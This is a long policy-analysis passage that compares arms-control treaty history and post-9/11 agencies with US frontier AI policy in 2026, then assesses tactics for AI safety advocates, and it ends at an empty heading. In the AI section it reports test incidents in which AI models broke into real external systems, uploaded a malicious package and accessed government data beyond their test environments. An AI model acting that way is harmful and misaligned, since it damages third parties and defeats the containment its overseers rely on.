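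### The withdrawal

George W. Bush, whose defence secretary was Rumsfeld and deputy defence secretary was Wolfowitz, wanted to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In early September 2001, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to restrict missile tests that would break the treaty. They dropped the restrictions after the attacks of September 11, although no missile defence could have stopped hijacked airliners. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on December 13, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

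Wolfowitz's career shows how long the losing side had prepared. In 1969 Nitze and Dean Acheson set up a small committee to defend Safeguard in Congress and hired him as one of its young researchers. Like the arms controllers, the hawks relied on trained successors, access to secrets and independent panels. They were also patient, and their last step was much easier, because ratifying the ABM Treaty had taken two-thirds of the Senate, while Bush could withdraw from it by sending a letter.

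The new policy then gained the protection that the treaty had lacked. The Pentagon began placing interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. Barack Obama, who had been sceptical of the system, added 14 for a total of 44, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the 1999 policy. The interceptors have succeeded in only a little over half of their tests, but few politicians want them removed. Supporters want them improved, and Donald Trump's administration is again proposing interceptors in orbit.

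### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

| Treaty | How it ended | Main reason Washington gave | What replaced its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, 1972 | US withdrawal, 2002 | Missile threats from smaller states | Nothing on defences; a 2002 treaty cut deployed warheads |
| INF, 1987 | US withdrawal, 2019 | Russian violation | Nothing |
| New START, 2010 | Expiry, February 2026 | Wanted a better treaty that included China | A promise of dialogue |

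The INF Treaty ended for a different reason from the ABM Treaty. Obama's administration, which wanted to keep the treaty, found in 2014 that Russia had violated it by testing a banned cruise missile. Years of meetings did not bring Russia back into compliance, and it deployed the missile. NATO supported the American finding when Trump withdrew in 2019. His officials also disliked the treaty because it left China free to build missiles that Russia and the United States could not, but a campaign by American hawks does not explain Russia's violation.

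New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but said it would respect the limits. Putin later offered to keep observing them after the treaty expired. Trump turned this down, as Daryl Kimball recounts in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the United States called for a new agreement that included China. As with Section 702, the expiry date favoured whoever was content to do nothing, but a simple vote could not have renewed New START because its one permitted extension had been used.

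*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After that period ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026) reported that the United States and Russia were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

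On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. The statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kimball points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

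China has little reason to accept a cap. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, which he called hard to do. But Xi's prepared remarks omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks.

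### Whether the treaties failed on their merits

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the treaties deserved to end. Supporters of the ABM Treaty had expected Moscow to build fewer missiles if it faced no American defence. Instead the Soviet arsenal grew rapidly, and a senior Soviet arms control official later described the American push for the treaty as a "pleasant surprise" that freed money for missiles. The Soviet Union also built an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington discovered in 1983 and Moscow admitted to only in 1989. Dodge argues that democracies keep such agreements while authoritarian states cheat, and that governments avoid confronting the cheating because they have staked their reputations on the treaty. She notes that many had predicted an arms race if the United States left the ABM Treaty,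 but its withdrawal was followed by a treaty cutting both arsenals.

Her strongest evidence concerns enforcement. Before the Senate approved New START, the State Department said that if Russia cheated, it would have to reckon with a quick American increase in deployed warheads. Russia stopped inspections and then suspended its participation in the treaty, but no such increase followed.

Her account of the ABM Treaty is less convincing. She contrasts Soviet growth with American restraint, but the United States roughly doubled its own strategic warheads in the 1970s by putting several on each missile, which the 1972 agreements allowed both countries to do. The treaty's supporters did promise too much, but that doesn't show that Moscow would have built less if it had faced an American defence. It might have built more missiles to overwhelm it. The warhead cuts of 2002 also had a drawback. The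 day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, an earlier treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

Organised opposition explains the end of the ABM Treaty better than Soviet cheating. Moscow had agreed to dismantle the radar, and Bush did not base his withdrawal on violations. The INF Treaty fits Dodge's argument much better. New START is a mixed case, since Russia had stopped carrying out most of it but was still offering to keep its central limits.

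Both camps have kept their institutions going. In his foreword to the paper, Keith Payne attacks "a well-funded American arms control industry", though two foundations funded the paper itself. Payne taught in a graduate programme founded by William Van Cleave, a member of Team B, whose work Dodge cites. She recommends that a "red team" monitor every future negotiation for mirror-imaging and similar errors, which would make something like Team B permanent.

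### The counterterrorism agencies after 9/11

The response to the September 11 attacks became far more entrenched than the ABM Treaty had been. Congress merged 22 agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security and created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the spy agencies. Chivvis and colleagues report that counterterrorism spending peaked at $260 billion in 2008, or 22 percent of the federal discretionary budget. In 2024 they found the reforms largely still in place. They attribute this to continued terrorist plots and to the number of officials and experts whose work had come to depend on the new strategy.

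Patashnik's argument fits this well, because the changes gave agencies, contractors and state governments a stake in keeping them, and Congress reorganised its committees around them. The agencies' purposes proved easier to change than their budgets. In 2025 Congress approved about $170 billion for border and immigration enforcement, most of it for Homeland Security, which Congress had created mainly to prevent terrorism.

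The intelligence director's office has been less secure. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports critics' view that Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after 2001. In July Bill Pulte, then the acting director, announced a 30 percent cut to the office's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The office mostly coordinates other agencies, so few contractors and no voters depend on it. The CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon had resisted its powers from the beginning and had little reason to defend it.

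## Which AI policies are entrenched in Washington and what moved in 2026

Jay Clayton, who took over the intelligence director's office after Pulte's cuts, also became Donald Trump's AI "czar" in October 2026, coordinating AI policy across the government. Two beliefs dominate that policy: that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and that binding federal safety rules would do more harm than good. The leaders of both parties support the race with China, but they have never agreed about the rules, even though politicians often cite the race as a reason to avoid them.

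### The race with China

On June 11, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI whose title ended with "American Dominance". Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said the country could not let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead.

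The dispute over AI chips is better evidence of consensus than a hearing with that title, where few senators would argue against leading. In the chip dispute, each party accuses the other of giving the lead away. Neither party's leaders have proposed letting China catch up, and a member who did would be easy to attack. The aim of staying ahead therefore meets the definition of a settled consensus, although it is only a few years old.

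Policymakers in Washington agree that the United States should stay ahead in AI, but not on what that requires. It could mean releasing models faster, denying China chips, or preventing an accident that would turn the public against the industry. A legislator can therefore support both the race and strict rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said his bill to regulate the largest AI developers would keep the United States the global leader.

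### The hands-off policy

In 2023 Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress had never passed a safety law for these models, so the companies were again free to decide how to test them and when to release them.

But Congress had not agreed that this was the right policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ban, voted to remove it. The vote overstates the senators' agreement, because members who liked the ban had little reason to go on record for it once it was certain to lose. Some opponents cared mainly about state laws that protect children or musicians and had no particular view on frontier models. Still,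 the vote shows that opposing the technology industry on AI rules carried little political risk, even for Republicans.

### From Mythos to the staff letter

The White House began to doubt its AI policy in May 2026 because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) calls this the first serious challenge to the doctrine that David Sacks helped write. Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, was Trump's AI czar for the first year and still advises him from outside. Officials considered reviewing frontier models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could slow American companies while China raced ahead. Trump weakened the plan before signing an order in June.

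Even the weaker plan unsettled companies that had expected a hands-off president. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that some in the industry now wished for Biden-style regulation. By early September the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some models but had not published it. Officials were also debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). Sacks opposed any new body and said a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. At the same time, American officials were urging other governments not to create AI regulators.

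On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Two days later Anthropic disclosed the first of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed their models had also entered real companies' systems. In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department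 website.

These incidents are weaker than Birkland's typical focusing event, because no member of the public died or lost a home, and most people learned of them from company statements. But they discredited an assumption behind the hands-off policy, that developers can at least contain their models during testing.

### The September warnings

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI developers sincerely believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Raw Story, *Existential threat divides White House*, 2026). Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly voiced fears that week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also supported slowing down.

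Politicians responded within days. On September 13 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution" and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Democrats who agreed the matter was urgent but had no common plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Others wanted a special committee or federal safety reviews. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

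On September 14 Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a "hoax", like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He asked why executives would want rules that could bankrupt their companies and argued that slowing down would waste the lead over China. That day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that robots would not take over. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start but now treated the warnings as an attack on his legacy.

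The next day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They cited the hacking incidents and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." They had introduced the bill a year earlier, so they had a proposal ready when the incidents happened. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several other efforts by members of both parties, including a bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to shut down an AI system.

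None of this produced a floor vote. Johnson, who had warned against smothering American innovation, let the House recess until after the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

The alarm did lead Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to join Sanders in urging the government to slow the AI race. In *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, Oliphant (2026) called their alliance perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Like the opponents of the Clipper chip, the two men agreed on what to stop but probably not on what should replace it.

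### How Trump came to sign an accord

Trump kept up his opposition for most of September. He promised a new government group for AI but said he would not allow development to slow, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws or regulations but creates no legal duty, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

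*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about a pact at a state dinner the week before, and that the idea came out of a conversation he had. He was probably not the only source, since Johnson had proposed a similar meeting on television two weeks earlier.

Senior officials had also met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of it. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was already running voluntary reviews of the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The accord therefore asked companies for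 little beyond what the administration was already encouraging.

Politics may also have mattered. Trump's approval ratings were at record lows, the elections were five weeks away, and the companies needed to show that they had a plan. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show which influenced Trump most.

Trump's position shifted only modestly, from denying that AI needed any checks to accepting checks that companies run themselves. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside testing before release.

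Reagan's aides wanted to borrow the word "freeze" to win over the movement's supporters, and the accord may have served a similar purpose. But Reagan's zero option shows that a politician can have trouble withdrawing an offer once others accept it. On December 3 the White House task force made one of the accord's vague promises specific by giving the companies until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

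Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, argues that audits and direct reports to company boards can work almost as well as regulation because of securities law. If a company tells investors that auditors approve of its safety work and conceals a bad report, the investors can sue. This gives companies an incentive, but securities law protects people who lose money on shares and does nothing directly for a hospital or school whose systems an AI agent breaks into.

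The reviews also depend on a few officials. Wiles has left her post, and the White House has been trying to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. A November Associated Press story, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

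### The three bills

By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations and would let the government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
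|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal as well as public use |
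| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator orders them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would turn the administration's current practice into law. That would matter because a company today can decline a review and release its model without breaking any law, although doing so might hurt its relations with the White House.

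The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require companies to keep people in control of development, so the government could forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. The act's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

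The proposed treatment of state AI laws changed quickly. In June, Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden these laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The first FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, combined audits, incident reports and risk assessments with uniform national standards so that companies would not face a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

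Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A simpler explanation is that the bills' sponsors no longer had to make concessions for Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill and only Democrats sponsor the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is better evidence of a shift because it has a Republican sponsor, though only one.

### The case against binding rules

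Sacks argues that the companies asking for regulation want to protect themselves from competitors. When Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the businesses they are supposed to restrain. As in other industries, the cost of complying with regulation can be a greater burden for small companies. If complying with an AI safety law cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

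The first FRONTIER Act dealt with this by scaling its requirements to the developer's size. Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than the strict bills for Sacks's claim that large companies are trying to capture the process. In October Politico published a draft law the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. If large companies are trying to capture the process, they are more likely to do it with a weak law than with one that puts government evaluators in their offices.

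Sacks also says that the leading companies can slow down voluntarily if they think they are moving too fast, and Johnson agrees. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors that don't, so each may want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. A rule that applies to all of them would solve that problem, but it would also bind companies that disagree about the danger, which Sacks objects to.

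Johnson's worry about innovation is most convincing where nobody knows what a good rule would look like. Kupor similarly warns against building a regulatory system on "a static set of knowledge", and Nvidia's redesigns to get around the chip limits support this point. The three bills partly address the problem by leaving the details to a regulator that can update them. That helps only if the regulator has enough skilled staff and works quickly, so starting with an 18-month delay weakens the approach.

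Trump and Sacks both argue that China would not slow down. The strength of that argument depends on whether a rule delays the release of models or their development. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. A 90-day review before release would halve their lead in the market, but their engineers could keep working on the next model during the review. Limits on development, such as those the SAFE AI Act allows, could eliminate their lead in the laboratory too. The China argument is therefore a weak reason to oppose testing, but a serious reason to be careful about a slowdown that only Americans observe.

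It is less clear that China would refuse a joint slowdown. Trump wrote on September 14 that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would not stand in the way of AI. But later that month, Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. A speech by Xi doesn't show that Chinese companies would accept limits, and Washington has not tried to find out whether they would. Trump rejected calls to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety the same week he signed the accord (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

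### What voters want

Polls show public support for AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) reported a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent did not trust AI executives and only 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. In December, a poll commissioned by the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

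The wording of the Gallup question favours regulation, because it mentions slower development but not China. People who say yes may also care more about prices or immigration when they vote. Sacks has backed a campaign of more than $100 million to help candidates who support Trump's AI agenda and punish those who favour tougher rules, and such spending works best on issues that few voters put first. Still, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, a swing state, said in September that Amodei's warning had persuaded him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up.

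### Which positions have changed

Washington has not overturned or seriously adjusted its aim of staying ahead of China. No party leader has given it up, and none of the three bills would replace it. The calls to slow down are the first real challenge to it from people Washington listens to, but many of those people want other countries to slow down too, which would preserve the American lead. The evidence of a challenge is also mostly statements from a few weeks in September, and no vote has tested them.

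The hands-off policy has moved further, partly because it never had a settled consensus behind it. The Senate's Republican leader is negotiating a bill to require safety tests, so opposing the policy carries little political risk. But its central rule, that companies decide for themselves how to test their models and when to release them, is still in force. The reviews, the accord and the December deadline are adjustments to that rule. None of them is based on a statute, so this president or the next could drop them as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

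Replacing the rule would take a law, which would need 60 votes in the Senate and could face Trump's veto. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policies seldom change while the administration defends them. This administration is divided, which should help the bills' supporters, but in September Basu thought agreement on federal rules was unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Partisanship could make agreement even harder. Trump has accused Democrats of stirring up the panic, and some people at the AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophe will start to sound like opposition to him.

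Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They will choose which witnesses testify and which bills reach the floor, and can issue subpoenas. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has already privately asked his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump's task force has 120 days to make its recommendations and should finish at about the same time.

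## How advice to AI safety advocates compares with the cases

From January 2027, advocates of binding rules on frontier AI will have new committee chairs to persuade. Most of the advice they have received from writers on AI policy resembles something campaigners tried in arms control, surveillance or export policy. Those cases offer a rough test of the advice, though AI differs from them in important ways.

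### Prepare proposals before an incident

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, advises advocates in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* to draft rules that no government would adopt today. Political interest in AI safety rises and falls, and the drafts should be ready if an incident or a startling new capability revives it.

NSC-68 and the Patriot Act both fit the advice to have a plan ready, because their supporters had worked out what they wanted before the shock came. But the losers often had plans too. Bill Clinton asked for wider wiretap powers after the Oklahoma City bombing, and Congress refused. George Kennan had a cheaper version of containment in 1950. Paul Nitze and Sam Nunn also held government positions that let them push a plan at the right moment, so an outside advocate with a finished bill still needs someone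 in office to promote it. In September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall members "if we had the solution".

People also disagree about whether to spend money on writing proposals or on promoting them. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate and calls that ratio backwards. The series argues that policy ideas need advocates to be enacted, and that nobody takes many of the good ones to the officials who could adopt them. It urges funders to move money and jobs from research to advocacy.

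The Nunn-Lugar law gives this argument some support, because Ashton Carter's team briefed senators as well as writing its study. But the case also shows the value of research written for an upcoming decision. Baumgartner and colleagues found that well-funded campaigns tend to provoke well-funded opponents, so more advocates might attract more opposition. The three-to-one ratio is also one author's estimate, and it doesn't show how much one more advocate would add.

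Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks waiting for an incident is itself dangerous. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he argues that most risks produce small harms that build support for rules, but AI might go well until a first serious accident that could be a catastrophe. In *Locked Down*, from August 2026, he added that laws passed in a scramble tend to give more power to the executive, and cited the Patriot Act. The example is apt because Congress did not substantially cut back the act's surveillance powers for more than a decade. Leicht would therefore pass a minimal law soon.

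### Find sponsors in both parties at the start

The LessWrong series also advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties before endorsing a bill. A rule associated with one party becomes a target for the other, as Joe Biden's order on AI testing did when Donald Trump returned to office. Leicht thought in 2025 that Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, but that Democrats didn't care enough about it to make it a priority.

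Nunn's proposal failed without a Republican partner and passed with one. The encryption bill of 1999, however, had 252 sponsors from both parties and never became law, although it helped push the administration into a settlement.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, had three sponsors from each party but failed to win over either side's allies. House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it the same day, writing in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from industry, civil society and labour. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that neither lead sponsor had a leadership role on the committee that would handle the bill.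 Nunn, by contrast, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his position probably mattered more than the exact balance of parties.

Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would require independent assessments of the biggest developers and spare smaller ones.

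Both versions contained preemption, which would let federal law override some state AI laws. Industry has long wanted this, and Republicans have usually required it in exchange for their support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate negotiators pairing preemption with a power to block dangerous models. This resembles the ratification premium, the concessions that dovish presidents make to get treaties ratified.

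To win support for their treaties, Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama backed spending on weapons that the treaties didn't cover, which left the treaties intact. Preemption, however, would remove existing safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft limited preemption to three years. The July bill had no such limit, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group also objected that preemption would start immediately, while the private market for safety assessments would take years to build.

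Not every Republican asks for preemption. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, praised it for bringing in "an outside set of eyes" and for leaving Utah free to write its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Safety advocates give up nothing by arguing from states' rights, but so far the argument has brought them only one Republican sponsor.

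### Ally with groups that have other grievances

Many people who dislike the AI industry care little about catastrophic risk. Parents worry about chatbots, unions about jobs, and musicians about the copying of their work. Safety groups joined them in 2025 to defeat the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Whittlestone supports serving other political goals only where they genuinely overlap with safety, as when better monitoring of AI also helps a government prepare for cyberattacks.

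Such an alliance runs into trouble when it has to accept a compromise. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the coalition against preemption is too broad to be reoriented easily, because child safety groups, unions and populists would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan over the June draft. The advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions, and one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. Leicht worries that politicians who see this will avoid the subject.

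The earlier cases support Leicht's description. The alliance that defeated the government's plans to hold encryption keys split up once companies could export their products. Critics of Section 702 have blocked long renewals but haven't won the warrant requirement many of them want.

Events since July make it harder to say who was right about tactics. Safety groups bet that refusing an early deal would get them better terms, and all three main frontier bills now leave stronger state laws in force. But the bills have fewer Republican supporters, Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and none of the three has passed.

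Leicht's remedy is to create many separate safety organisations, so that a free-market Republican and a left-wing populist can each hear the case for AI safety from people they trust. That might also reduce the counterspending that a single prominent group attracts. In a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, Public First, a network of safety-minded political committees, and its industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, spent heavily on opposite sides of Alex Bores's campaign. Bores lost, and Leicht thinks neither side got much for its money.

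The shift on China supports Leicht's approach, because the phrase "strategic competition" let groups with different aims back the same change, which became policy. The nuclear freeze supports the opposite approach, because a single clear demand built a mass movement, but the freeze never became law.

### Present the issue as national security

By 2025 many advocates had begun to say "AI security" instead of "AI safety", hoping that Republicans would listen. Leicht thought the new name would fool nobody unless the agenda changed too. The 1991 law on Soviet weapons supports this view, because its sponsors changed the bill's contents as well as its label.

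Security language wins support most easily when a bill is aimed at a foreign adversary. In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber introduced a bill to help AI companies share information about distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) described these attacks as a national security risk. American companies give up much less by sharing information about foreign rivals than by letting the government stop a model release.

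In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the security argument can lower safety standards. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and helped found the study of technological risk. Starr suggested that nuclear power should kill no more than one person in 10,000 a year, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He thought engineers should measure the risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have used the race with China to skip that public decision and set the limits themselves.

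This history complicates the argument a little, because Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry doesn't have to lower standards, but it helps an industry argue that there is no time for anyone else to set them.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries about who ends up in charge. A 2026 executive order gives the National Security Agency a central part in deciding which models raise security concerns, and outsiders can't check that work once it becomes secret. The surveillance cases support this concern, since the NSA collected Americans' phone records for years with a secret court's approval. In the Team B case, Richard Pipes moved the argument about missile defence from physics to Soviet intentions, and the physicists lost much of their authority. People who know how to test models may likewise lose influence as AI policy becomes more a matter for intelligence officials.

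### Keep expert testimony united

Leicht describes how the early AI safety movement worked by getting independent experts in front of political leaders, who knew they understood little about AI and were glad of the help. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly, and Britain went on to found an AI safety institute and hold the first international AI safety summit in 2023.

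Leicht thinks that approach no longer works, because politicians now believe they understand AI and most experts have taken sides. Anyone can look up where an expert stood on SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A reader of the essay compared this to the fight over the nuclear test ban, in which equally eminent scientists contradicted one another and all lost some authority.

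Unity among experts is also not always enough to change policy. Six of the seven science and research advisers whom Lyndon Johnson met in 1967 opposed a missile defence, and Johnson approved one anyway. Later critics disagreed about much else, but they had more success because they agreed on the simple point that cheap decoys would defeat the system.

AI experts can't present a united view of the danger because they disagree about how probable the severe risks are, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes. They can agree on narrower proposals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans. More than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, had by then signed the July letter asking for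 tools to pace automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Neither position settles whether the government should be able to stop a model, which is where the bills differ most from current policy.

The alarm of September 2026 suggests that Leicht was only partly right about experts. Politicians responded within days to warnings from people inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These insiders may have been persuasive because many of them stood to gain from a faster industry. Similarly, in the theory of hawks and doves, support is most informative when it comes from someone who had reasons to refuse it. But the insiders' stake in the industry also invites suspicion, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, answered that the companies wanted rules that would hold back their competitors.

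### Use must-pass bills and expiry dates

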